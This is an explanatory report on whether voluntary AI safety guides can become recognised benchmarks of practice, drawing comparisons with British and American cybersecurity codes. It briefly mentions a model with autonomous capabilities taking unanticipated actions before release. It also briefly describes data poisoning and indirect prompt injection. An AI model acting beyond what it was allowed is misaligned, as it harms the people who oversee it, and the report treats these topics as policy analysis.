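# Can a voluntary best-practice guide become the recognised benchmark for AI safety practice?

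## What is a voluntary best-practice guide, and when does it count as a benchmark?

A best-practice guide in AI safety recommends specific practices to the people who build and release AI models, such as which tests to run before a release and what to monitor afterwards. No law requires developers to follow it. Industry groups, non-profits and governments all publish such guides, and several of them hope that practitioners and policymakers will adopt theirs as the reference standard. If that happened, a customer or an auditor would judge whether an AI company had behaved responsibly by comparing its practices with the guide.

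The guides concern foundation models. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that many different applications build on. The same model may underlie both a customer-service bot and a coding assistant, so a flaw in it can appear in both. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, once more capable models are released.

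One of the two publishers that matter most for this question is the Partnership on AI, a charity set up by technology companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions, with early grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. According to its *Transparency and Governance* page, philanthropic and corporate donations now pay for its work, and its bylaws give companies and non-profits equal numbers of directors. The MacArthur Foundation, which made it a grant in 2022, counted more than 100 partner organisations. Its guide for developers, *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, addresses the companies that train the models, partly because of what the Partnership calls their "outsized impact on the ecosystem".

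The other publisher, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a 501(c)(6) non-profit, the American tax category for business associations, according to its *Our mission* page. Member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives fill its board. It is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report*.

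For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. A new model that ranks third today can therefore qualify, provided the two ahead of it have been widely deployed for less than a year. The checklist version of the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* uses a looser definition, under which a model could count as frontier if it meets at least some of four criteria, one of which is the ability to take actions in the real world and not merely process information. The two bodies could easily disagree about whether a given model is frontier, and so about which advice applies to it.

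### Soft law and five kinds of document

Lawyers use the term soft law for rules or guidance that set expectations of conduct but that no authority can directly enforce. Hard law means the statutes that legislatures pass and the regulations that governments issue under them. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a report funded by Google's philanthropic arm, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) class standards, certification programmes, codes of conduct and statements of principle as soft law. They cite an earlier survey of more than 600 AI soft-law programmes and a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards, and they describe firms that are unsure which to comply with. A new guide has to compete with these programmes and standards for the attention of the same few safety teams.

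Best-practice guides are easy to confuse with four other kinds of document, because all five may recommend similar things in similar language. They differ in who writes them, whom they address and what happens if the addressee ignores them.

| Document | Who writes it | Whom it addresses | What happens to those who ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-practice guide | An industry group, a non-profit or a government institute | Practitioners at any developer | Nothing, unless somebody else chooses to judge by it |
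| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often jointly with governments | The public and the governments involved | Criticism for a broken promise, and possibly action by a consumer-protection agency |
| Frontier safety framework | The developer itself | Its own staff, with outsiders reading along | Whatever the company decides, plus criticism |
| Technical standard | A recognised standards body, through a formal consensus procedure | Any organisation within the standard's scope | Usually nothing directly, though a law or a customer may demand compliance |
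| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within the statute's scope | Penalties from a regulator or a court |

New guides still appear. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, gives advice on writing model specifications, the documents in which a developer describes how its models should behave. A month earlier, Britain's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute is a government body, but its guide is not law. In it, the institute offers to help developers establish best practice and says it does not wish to "mandate requirements".

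A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to do something that no law requires of it. A guide sets out what developers in general should do, whereas a commitment names the company making it, so critics can hold that company to its words. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes one from autumn 2026, in which leading American developers promised the White House four things: internal controls on their models, an empowered team to run those controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the arrangement. Cato, a think tank that welcomes the approach, also passes on the suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, could punish a company that broke its promise. The word "directly" in the definition of soft law matters here, because the agency would be enforcing only the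 general rule against misleading people, not the commitment itself. So far this is only a suggestion, and a company weighing up its promises might reasonably discount it.

Commitments also bind only those who make them. In November 2026 ten AI companies and six countries backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was still unclear how the call would be enforced.

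A frontier safety framework is a developer's own published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. People often confuse these frameworks with the Frontier Model Forum's publications because the Forum writes about them. The Forum's annual report calls frameworks "a new risk management instrument" and lists technical reports on how to carry them out, covering subjects such as risk thresholds and third-party assessment. Those technical reports are guides that a company may consult when writing its own framework, which it can later revise. The same relationship holds between model specifications and the advice from Kembery and colleagues.

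A technical standard goes through a formal consensus procedure at a recognised body such as ISO, the international standards organisation. Its legal force varies by jurisdiction. Faveri and colleagues report that China makes its domestic AI standards mandatory. In the European Union, companies that meet the harmonised standards now being prepared for the AI Act will be presumed to comply with it. Elsewhere a standard may be no more binding than a guide, although its consensus procedure gives it a better claim to represent a whole field. Guides can also inform formal standards, and the AI Security Institute says it wants the best practice it helps develop to do so later.

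A statute can require much of what the voluntary guides recommend, as a recent Australian proposal shows. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate duties for frontier AI companies, including security controls, independent evaluation and published safety frameworks. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, stresses that there is no draft bill or starting date yet. The plan would add a regulator and "significant penalties", which the voluntary guides lack.

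A document's effect on a company depends much less on its wording than on who backs it and who is prepared to use it. Letting outsiders test a model, for example, appears in much the same form in three of these documents. For certain frontier models, the Partnership on AI recommends that developers consult independent third parties to audit them, but it places this above the minimum and concedes that robust third-party auditing is still an open challenge. The companies behind the Paris call have promised to permit some independent testing, and the Australian plan would require them to allow it. A developer that refused all outside testing would be ignoring optional advice in the first case, breaking a promise in the second and, if the plan becomes law, risking a penalty in the third.

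### Two meanings of "benchmark"

In AI, "benchmark" usually means a test that scores a model. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, uses 322 questions, some with photographs and micrographs, to measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. The Frontier Model Forum lists it among the projects funded by the AI Safety Fund, a research fund that the Forum's founding members support.

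The older and more general meaning of "benchmark" is a reference for judging conduct, in this case an organisation's. A guide could become a benchmark of practice only in this sense. If a developer's new model does alarmingly well on the virology questions, the score shows what the model can do, but a company can handle even a dangerous model carefully. An outsider can't tell from the score whether the developer ran the test before or after release, whether anyone with authority to delay the launch saw the result, or whether the company added safeguards because of it. To judge those things, the outsider needs some account of what a careful developer would have done, and a best-practice guide could provide one.

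### Four signs of recognition

A guide becomes a benchmark of practice only when people other than its publisher treat it as one, which they can do in four observable ways.

1. **Practitioners use the guide by default.** A safety team planning a release starts from it, and team members feel they need a reason to depart from it. Taking part in the drafting does not count. Staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sat in the working group for the Partnership's guide, yet the Partnership on AI warns readers not to take the text as representing the views of contributors or their organisations.
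2. **Policymakers cite it.** The guide turns up by name in a law, an official code or a government's own advice.
3. **Assessors judge against it.** An auditor, a certifier or a regulator compares a particular company with the guide and can report that the company fell short. For this the text has to be something a company can fail. The Partnership asks developers to see that data workers earn more than the local living wage, which an auditor could check against a payroll. It also asks for "comprehensive cybersecurity standards", and there the auditor would have to supply most of the standard.
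4. **Departing from it has consequences.** A company that goes its own way loses a contract or a certificate, say, or finds itself in a weaker position in court.

Use and citation show that a guide has influence. It is harder for a guide to gain some power over companies that would rather not comply, and it can have either without the other. Assessments against the guide and consequences for falling short show that it has this power.

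The AI Principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation made up mainly of richer countries, are a fair example, though they are more general than a guide. Faveri and colleagues credit the Principles, which date from 2019, with a significant role in regulation and policy in the EU, Japan, Canada and Latin America, and count them among the few soft-law efforts that seem to have prevailed over their rivals. Policymakers plainly cite them. The evidence that practitioners use them by default is weaker, and rests mostly on that overall judgement and the observation that the Principles give industry broad norms to work from. Faveri and colleagues also class the Principles as non-enforceable. The Principles set no pass mark for an assessor to apply, and do not themselves penalise a company that disregards them. They have shaped what governments ask of AI companies, but have not become a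 standard for judging whether a particular company falls short.

The stated ambitions of the AI guides' publishers fit the same four signs unevenly. The Partnership on AI says that its guidelines "establish a normative baseline", and labels the lower tier of its recommendations "suggested minimum practices". Its checklist adds that the framework is "meant to inform emerging regulatory frameworks", including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Partnership says it does not want to replace regulation, but it is seeking use and citation. The word "minimum" also points towards assessment, since a company can fall below a minimum, but "suggested" makes that implication much weaker.

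The Forum's stated aim is more modest. The first of its three mandates, according to the Frontier Model Forum mission page, is to "identify best practices and support standards development", which leaves the standards themselves to other bodies. Identifying a practice is also different from setting a norm. The Forum describes its report on capability assessments, the procedures for finding out whether a model has dangerous abilities, as "a snapshot of current practices" in the industry. An assessor who judges the leading firms against what they already do will seldom find one of them deficient, though a developer outside the group might fare worse.

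## What do the existing guides tell a developer to do, and who refers to them?

The Partnership on AI released its guidance for public comment in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, and expanded it in 2024. More than 40 institutions took part, according to *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the Partnership's post addressed to European policymakers. The guidance has 22 possible guidelines, and a developer should follow different ones depending on how capable its model is and how it plans to release it.

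A developer can enter its type of model and type of release on the Partnership on AI's website and get a tailored list of recommended practices. The three types of model are specialised models with a narrow purpose, advanced models (narrow or general), and frontier models. There are four types of release. Under closed development, the model stays inside the company, which may build it into its own products. A research release demonstrates a new technique. Under restricted release, outsiders use the model through an API or a hosted service but don't get a copy. Under open release, anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves.

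Every guideline has baseline practices, and all but one also have recommended practices. For incident reporting, the baseline is to open secure channels for reports from staff and outsiders, and to notify regulators and partners of critical incidents. The recommended practice is to contribute anonymised data to a shared incident tracker. Many of the other recommended practices also involve collaborating or publishing more, and only some are stricter versions of the baseline. A company could therefore follow many of the recommended practices by joining working groups.

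### One frontier model, two kinds of release

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model and uses it only inside its own products. The Partnership on AI checklist for this case contains eight guidelines:

1. Scan for new risks, with experiments that look for dangerous capabilities and possible misuse.
2. Develop in steps: forecast what the model will be able to do, start small, and test at each stage.
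3. Look for security weaknesses through which someone could steal or tamper with the model.
4. Set up risk-management structures, such as an independent safety board, and define when a model should not be released.
5. Evaluate the model's safety internally, using reviewers from several disciplines, and document the results.
6. Red-team the model, which means having people attack it deliberately to find its faults. Some of them should be independent experts.
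7. Treat data workers fairly, with clear instructions and the right to opt out of tasks as well as decent pay.
8. Measure and report environmental costs.

If the same developer then offers the model to customers through an API, all 22 guidelines apply. The first of the 14 additions is a "pre-systems card", which the developer should write before development to set out its plans for training data, testing and risk management. The Partnership on AI recommends adding a safety case, a written argument that the model is safe enough to develop.

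Four more additions apply before release. The developer should give external evaluators enough access, computing resources and time to test the model properly. The 2024 checklist also lists consulting independent auditors as a baseline practice. The developer should publish its test methods, results and known limitations, along with a "key ingredient list" that can include the model's size, architecture and computing budget. It should write documentation for the companies that will build on the model, and set up safeguards such as identity checks, usage limits and content filters.

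After release, the developer should monitor the model, set up incident reporting, and decide in advance when it would restrict, suspend or retire the model. It should also help develop common standards for reporting on use and violations. The last five additions concern society at large. The developer should be open to third-party inspection, carry out human rights assessments, provide channels for feedback, label synthetic content, and disclose severe risks to jobs.

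Some of these additions are easier for an outsider to check than others. An auditor could check whether a pre-systems card exists and whether it is dated before the training run. The key ingredient list is harder to fail, because the Partnership says only what the list "can include" and lets developers withhold findings when they themselves judge that publication "carries sufficient risk of harm".

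The Partnership reasons that a model needs more safeguards as more people can reach it. This works well for misuse by customers but less well for dangers that arise inside the company. Its checklist for closed deployment has no guideline on monitoring a model in use, reporting incidents or retiring a model, even though the Partnership expects that closed deployment may become more common. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in its report on testing, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, that some risks can arise before release. A model with autonomous capabilities might take unanticipated actions in a controlled setting, and a capable adversary might steal the weights during training.

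The closed checklist also seems to contain editing errors. It describes the release type with the text for restricted release, and it refers developers to "guidance below on public reporting" that doesn't appear below. Anyone judging a company by this text would have to decide whether a closed developer needs to publish anything.

### Open release and the 2024 expansion

The Partnership's third checklist covers an advanced model, one step below the frontier, whose weights the developer releases openly. For frontier models, the Partnership advises developers to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access". Because the third checklist covers a less capable model, the comparison below reflects both lower capability and wider release.

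| | Frontier, closed | Frontier, restricted | Advanced, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the list | 8 guidelines | 22 guidelines | 15 measures |
| Testing by outsiders | Independent experts red-team the model | The same, plus external evaluators and auditors | Outside researchers can have controlled access |
| Monitoring in use | None listed | Continuous monitoring | Public forums and user reports, with direct monitoring where a service runs the model |
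| Withdrawal | None listed | Restrict, suspend or retire | Stop hosting or change the licence, though copies remain |
| Data workers and environment | Included | Included | None listed |

The Partnership on AI's open list groups its 15 measures by whether they prevent misuse, detect it or respond to it, instead of dividing them into baseline and recommended practices as the other two lists do. It also describes the difficulties with most measures. For example, a developer can embed watermarks in a model's images, but the Partnership concedes that no robust method exists for text. It also concedes that a developer cannot decommission systems that other people have built on weights they already hold. Because developers cannot control much of what happens after an open release, the list relays a suggestion that they hold open models to a higher standard of testing beforehand.

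It also assigns each measure to particular actors, which was the main addition in 2024. Respondents in the public comment period had argued that the companies training models could not be solely responsible for them once others were modifying and distributing them, so the new text covers three more groups.

Model adapters fine-tune an existing model, or train it further, for a purpose such as medicine. The Partnership asks them to build safety measures suited to that purpose and to preserve the original developer's safeguards. Hosting services, such as Hugging Face, let others download or run models. They should moderate what they host, review its documentation, and act against users who break the rules. The Partnership also suggests that they might review some models before upload, but warns that this could make a host look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform. Application developers,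 who build the products people use, should filter content, tell users when a machine generated it, and watch for misuse.

Even so, the original developers are among the primary actors for 12 of the 15 measures. The exceptions are moderation of hosted models, safety measures for particular uses, and penalties for users. The wording is looser than in the frontier checklists, often using "can" and "could" instead of "conduct" and "establish". A host that declined to review documentation could point out that the Partnership had said only that hosts "could" do so.

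### What the Frontier Model Forum describes

The Frontier Model Forum starts from the practices of its member firms. Its *Publications* page lists five technical reports since April 2025. The newest, from February 2026, covers advanced cyber risks. The page also lists shorter briefs, the latest from July 2026.

The report on capability assessments is the most useful as a manual. It describes three methods that a firm might apply in turn to find out whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

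The quickest option is a relative assessment, in which the firm compares the new model's scores on biology tests with those of an older model that it considered safe to release. If the new model does consistently worse, the firm may stop there, after a few days' work. If it does better, the firm can turn to a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify what usually prevents a novice from succeeding, such as a lack of practical laboratory skill, and the firm tests whether the model can make up for it. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks, sometimes longer.

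If a model removes every bottleneck the experts can identify, the developer may need to run a threat simulation. Novices attempt a simulated version of the key steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the developer compares their success rates to measure how much the model helped. The Forum warns against reading too much into a negative result, because the trial may have been too small or badly designed. It adds that firms often run the methods in parallel.

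The report gives no rule for acting on the results. The Frontier Model Forum says the report does not give detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to require more safeguards, and leaves that to future work. The Forum's annual report describes a separate brief, from May 2025, as highlighting "emerging industry consensus" on a core biosafety threshold. The threshold marks the point at which a model's biological capabilities "may require" further assessment or stronger safeguards, wording that leaves much to each firm's discretion.

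The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists protective measures. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, detect misuse with automated filters, limit who has access, or help outsiders build their own defences. The Forum also acknowledges weaknesses. For instance, researchers have tried to make trained models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but a modest amount of further training may restore it.

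The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outsiders can help a developer by confirming its own tests, probing the model with different methods, or supplying expertise it lacks. The Forum says the report describes current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards", which it says do not exist yet.

### The British menu and the Berkeley profile

The UK government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* in October 2023, partly to help readers understand and compare the safety policies it had asked leading companies to publish before its summit. The document covers nine processes, including model evaluation, security, reporting of vulnerabilities and controls on training data. Leading companies had already committed to six of them that July. The government calls the document a "potential menu" and says it is not mandating any combination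 of policies.

The British text is, however, more exact than the Partnership's or the Forum's on one subject, responsible capability scaling. It describes how a company could set risk thresholds in advance, decide which safeguards each threshold would trigger, and prepare to pause if those safeguards were not ready. The thresholds should be specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one, which means an assessor could use them. The company still chooses where to set them, although the government suggests consulting outsiders and telling the authorities when a model crosses one.

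The fourth guide comes from the University of California, Berkeley, and builds on the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American government's standards agency. That framework is voluntary and applies to all kinds of AI systems. It divides risk management into four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (identifying risks in context), Measure (assessing them) and Manage (deciding what to do about them). An unsigned web page, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, reports that version 1.0 was still the published version in April 2026, with a revision pending.

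In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) go through the subcategories of a general risk-management framework and add advice for foundation-model developers. They describe nine high-priority steps as "baseline or minimum expectations" for anyone using the profile. These include setting limits on the risk the developer will tolerate, identifying foreseeable misuse, red-teaming the model, and tracking important risks even when the developer can't yet measure them. The developer should revisit all nine whenever it makes a go/no-go decision about a major stage of development or release.

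Barrett and colleagues also hope the profile will help deployers, evaluators and regulators judge how far developers have followed best practice. To support this, they published a trial of the profile on existing models and a document mapping its advice to standards and regulations. Of the four guides, this one comes closest to describing itself as a benchmark of practice.

NIST has been drafting more specific advice. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1, is the second public draft of a guide to preventing people from using models to threaten public safety or national security. It revises a draft from July 2024. In its announcement, NIST said it had used comments from more than 70 experts and added an appendix on ways to evaluate models.

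Comments on the second draft of NIST's AI 800-1 closed on 15 March 2025, the last step in the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, in a copy from December 2025. A March 2026 update to an audit firm's blog post, *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), describes the draft as still active, but only as of August 2025. Neither source records a final version or establishes the draft's status in late 2026, so a developer that follows AI 800-1 may be working from a text that NIST never finished.

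### Where companies' own frameworks agree

The guides matter less if companies have already converged without them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has tracked companies' frontier safety frameworks since they first appeared. The first edition of its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), drew on three detailed policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By December 2025 METR had twelve to study, and the new edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counts how many of them contain each of nine elements.

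| Element | Frameworks that contained it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that avoids underestimating the model | 7 |

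The companies' policies broadly agree, but they agree least on the elements that would burden a company most. All twelve companies said they would update their policies, but four set no conditions for halting development. METR recorded only whether each element was present and did not assess its quality.

Frameworks that share an element can also differ in substance. Several set a biological threshold based on how much a model helps someone with modest training. Anthropic's threshold, which also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, was met if the model could "significantly help" a person with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's was met if the model gave a novice "meaningful" assistance beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's was met if the model added expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. A model could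 plausibly cross one of these thresholds and not another.

METR's nine elements closely resemble what the British government calls responsible capability scaling, but policies of this kind existed before the British guide. METR introduced the idea earlier in 2023, and the first company to pilot such a policy did so in September, a month before the guide appeared. The government said it was collecting practices that some companies already followed and others were discussing. The guide may have influenced companies since then, but the resemblance alone cannot show that.

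The Partnership's guidance covers much more than the frameworks do. None of METR's nine elements concerns data workers, the environment, human rights or jobs. A company that based its framework on the Partnership's list would probably have mentioned at least some of these.

### Three questions for each guide

To use a guide as a benchmark, an assessor needs to know how firm its advice is, where any limit lies and whose decision to examine. None of the four guides makes its central advice a "must", and they differ on limits and on whose decision to examine.

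| Guide | How firm is the wording? | Does it give thresholds? | Does it name who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Direct instructions for frontier models, often "can" or "could" for open ones | No. It asks developers to set some of their own, for example on job risks | No. It suggests structures such as independent safety boards |
| Frontier Model Forum | Mostly description of what developers "may" or "typically" do | Not in the capability report. A separate brief covers biology | In general terms: designated decision-makers, often separate from the testers |
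| UK government | A menu of options | No. It explains how a company can set testable ones | The company, with internal accountability and outside checks |
| Barrett and colleagues | "Should", with nine steps as a minimum | No. The developer sets its own risk tolerance | The developer, with documented roles |

The most serious obstacle to using these guides as a benchmark is that they contain no thresholds. A company can follow any of them and still set its own limit so high that no model ever reaches it. Leaving thresholds out is defensible, because the science of testing is young and a number fixed in 2023 might have looked wrong by 2025. But an assessor using only these texts can mostly judge whether a company has a process, and much less often whether the process led to a safe decision.

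The Forum avoids prescription, but it is surprisingly helpful on who decides whether to release a model. It describes decision-makers who have the authority to stop a release and formal responsibility for the remaining risk. This is meant to keep responsibility from being spread so widely that nobody holds it. An auditor could ask a company to name them. However, the Forum presents this arrangement as typical, not required.

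### Who refers to the guides?

The first sign of recognition is that practitioners use a guide by default. The OECD's Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI invites people who have used a tool to describe their experience, but its entry for the Partnership on AI guidance has no use cases. This is weak evidence that the guidance isn't being used, since a busy safety team has little reason to fill in a form for the OECD. In 2023, the Partnership announced a plan to bring together a group that would apply the guidance and report publicly on case examples each year. Such reports would be much better evidence of whether practitioners use it.

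Companies' frameworks are the more obvious place to look. METR quotes nine frameworks on capability thresholds, and no citation of the four guides or of AI 800-1 was found in those passages. The full frameworks were not checked, and they could easily cite a guide elsewhere, such as in an introduction or a list of references. The passages show at most that companies describe their thresholds as their own work.

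The Partnership directs readers to the Frontier Model Forum for help with risk assessment and model evaluation, and to a draft of the Berkeley profile for security. The Forum's capability report lists the publications it draws on, among them its members' own frameworks, work by METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, and NIST's AI 800-1. That list does not appear to include the Partnership's guidance, even though the two bodies have several companies in common and staff from some of those companies helped to draft the guidance. The most likely explanation is that someone writing about how to test a model for biological risk needs methods, and the Partnership's guidance tells developers to test but explains little about how.

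The second sign is citation by policymakers. The OECD lists the Partnership's guidance in its catalogue but states that it neither vets nor endorses the tools there. The listing makes the guidance easier to find, but it does not mean that any government has adopted it. The Forum has presented its views to policymakers directly. Its publications page lists testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 and several formal comments to American agencies, including one on the first draft of AI 800-1. Legislators and officials have heard its views, but this falls short of citing its reports as a standard.

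Other government documents were not checked for citations of the guides, so it is still unknown whether most of the guides show the second sign. The NIST framework is the clearest exception, since some laws refer to it by name. When METR updated its comparison in 2025, it added passages from the EU's code of practice and California's Senate Bill 53 to show what regulators expected of the policies it was comparing.

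## How has voluntary guidance become a benchmark in other fields, and when has it failed?

Practitioners may adopt a guide because it is useful, and policymakers may cite it for convenience, but usually only someone with authority over companies can judge them against it and penalise them for ignoring it. Two voluntary cybersecurity guides, one in Britain and one in the United States, have gained some backing from such authorities. A British guide to AI security has begun to gain it too, whereas the American chemical industry tried to manage without it.

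### A British code for connected devices

In 2018 many household gadgets still reached the shops with the same username and password on every unit, such as "admin" for both. The UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) appeared on 14 October that year. (IoT stands for "internet of things", meaning everyday objects that connect to the internet, from baby monitors to door locks.) It contains 13 guidelines, mostly for manufacturers, and the government put three of them first because it expected them to bring the largest benefits soonest:

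1. No default passwords that are the same on every device.
2. A public contact for people who find security flaws, as part of a policy on handling their reports.
3. Timely software updates, with a published minimum period for which the company will supply them.

The first guideline is easy to test, since an inspector could buy two identical cameras and compare their passwords. Others are more open to interpretation, such as the guideline that services should keep working through a network failure "as far as reasonably possible". The government also made the code easy to adopt by publishing a document that linked each guideline to existing standards and by saying it hoped future certification schemes would align with it.

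Within months, ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, took up the British code. It published a technical specification based on the code, TS 103 645, in February 2019, according to SCL's *DCMS publishes consultation response on consumer IoT security*. A full European standard, EN 303 645, followed in June 2020. A manufacturer in Germany or Korea with no particular reason to follow British government advice now had a document from a recognised standards body to follow.

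Manufacturers took up the code much less readily than policymakers did. In May 2019, seven months after publishing it, the government was already consulting on regulation. In July 2020 the minister responsible, Matt Warman, said that change had "not been swift enough" despite "widespread adoption" of the guidelines, in a statement quoted in The Conversation's *Are your devices spying on you?* The UK government's *Government response to the call for views* helps explain how adoption could be widespread while change was slow. It counts the code's adoption abroad and in international standards as successes, but criticises parts of the industry for still using universal default passwords.

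The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act followed in 2022. Its detailed rules, the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023), took effect on 29 April 2024.

Only three of the 13 guidelines became mandatory, while the other ten remain voluntary. The law also weakened the third. The code had told companies to supply timely updates and to say for how long, but the law requires a manufacturer only to state the minimum period for which the product will receive security updates, as InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* explains. A company could apparently choose a very short period, provided it stated that period. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had advised that the top three guidelines would make the most fundamental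 difference and were proportionate, according to a presentation from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

InterTradeIreland reports that products meeting the European standard EN 303 645 are presumed to comply with the Regulations. Manufacturers declare their own compliance without outside testing, and a government office enforces the rules. The Regulations refer to one dated version of the standard, so a later edition would not change the legal position until the government amended the Regulations.

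The evidence on whether companies now behave better is thin. The best numbers concern the second guideline and come from an IoT Security Foundation series on how many manufacturers have a disclosure policy. The eighth and latest report is *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (2026). *IoT Security Foundation survey highlights lack of vulnerability reporting* says the share rose from just under 10% to just over 13% between two early surveys. The Internet of All Things gives 21.6% for the November 2021 report, and Rowe's *Consumer IoT product vulnerability disclosure* gives 35.59% for the seventh. For 2025, IoT Insider gives 46.5% in Europe, 45.2% in North America and 34.5% in Asia.

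There has been progress, but most manufacturers still lacked a policy more than six years after the code was published. The surveys cover companies worldwide, including many that may not sell in Britain. They also have no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of the code from that of the law or of growing concern about hacking. Copper Horse, the firm that carries out the surveys, predicts that without regulation it might take until around 2040 before every manufacturer has a policy.

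Britain has since had a similar experience with the connected devices that businesses buy. In 2022 the government and the National Cyber Security Centre published 11 voluntary principles for these devices. ISMS.online's *The government is consulting on an enterprise IoT security law*, a blog post from a compliance-software vendor, reports that by the government's own account awareness and uptake "remained low". Digital Watch's *UK government reviews regulatory options for enterprise connected devices* reports that 78% of respondents to a government call for views supported new legal duties for manufacturers, and that the government now says it will assess options for regulation. In the meantime, it will ask manufacturers to use the voluntary principles.

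### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

In the United States, Executive Order 13636 of February 2013 directed NIST to develop a voluntary cybersecurity framework for critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks. NIST worked on it with industry and published the first version on 12 February 2014. This Cybersecurity Framework is separate from NIST's later AI Risk Management Framework.

The 2014 version divided security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It set no pass mark. An organisation describes its present practices in one "profile" and the practices it wants in another, then works to close the gap. Two organisations can therefore both use the framework sincerely and end up with quite different levels of security.

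In May 2017, Executive Order 13800 required the head of every federal agency to use the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, or any successor document, to manage cyber risk. Agency heads had 90 days to report on their plans for implementing it. The framework remained voluntary for private companies.

Ohio then gave private companies a reason to follow NIST's framework. Its Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, is a safe harbour, a legal provision that protects those who follow a named standard from some or all liability. When customers sue a company, claiming that inadequate security let hackers steal their personal data, the company has a defence if it maintained and complied with a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a framework listed in the statute. The list includes NIST's framework and others such as the ISO 27000 family of standards.

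The Ohio legislature stated that it was not creating a minimum standard. A company that ignores every listed framework therefore breaks no rule, but it gives up a defence it might need. Unlike the British Regulations, the act gives companies a year to conform to the new version when a publisher revises a listed framework. Lawmakers have since proposed safe harbours for AI too.

The framework has no pass mark, but in Ohio it doesn't need to settle every case, because a court can decide whether a particular company's programme "reasonably conforms" to it. Vague wording is less of a problem for a guide when somebody has the authority to interpret it. The AI guides are also vaguely worded, but for most of them nobody has that authority.

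This history shows how the framework gained legal standing, but not whether it made federal agencies or Ohio's companies harder to hack. Testing that would require comparing them with similar organisations that did not use the framework.

### A code for AI security on the same route

In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. Like the earlier device code, it has 13 principles, and it then followed almost the same route, but faster.

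| Step | Connected devices | AI security |
|---|---|---|
| British government code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | TS 103 645, February 2019 | TS 104 223, April 2025 |
| European standard | EN 303 645, June 2020 | EN 304 223, December 2025 |
| Legal duties | Three guidelines, from April 2024 | None listed |

ETSI (2025) announced the specification on 23 April and called it an "international benchmark" in the headline. It covers five phases of a system's life with 13 principles, which expand into 72 more detailed ones that users can track. The standard that followed, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is dated December 2025, and ETSI announced it on 15 January 2026, according to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes new standard setting baseline cybersecurity requirements*. techUK's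 *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains that the standard builds on the British code and on earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

The main change from the specification to the standard was who had approved the text. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that national standards organisations voted for EN 304 223. They can then issue it as a national standard, as Estonia and Slovenia have done. No law appears to support it yet. The catalogue of Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. A developer that follows the standard should not expect the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard gives under the EU's AI Act.

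The standard also covers only part of what people mean by AI safety. It treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, and its scope includes generative AI. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, the standard addresses risks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read.

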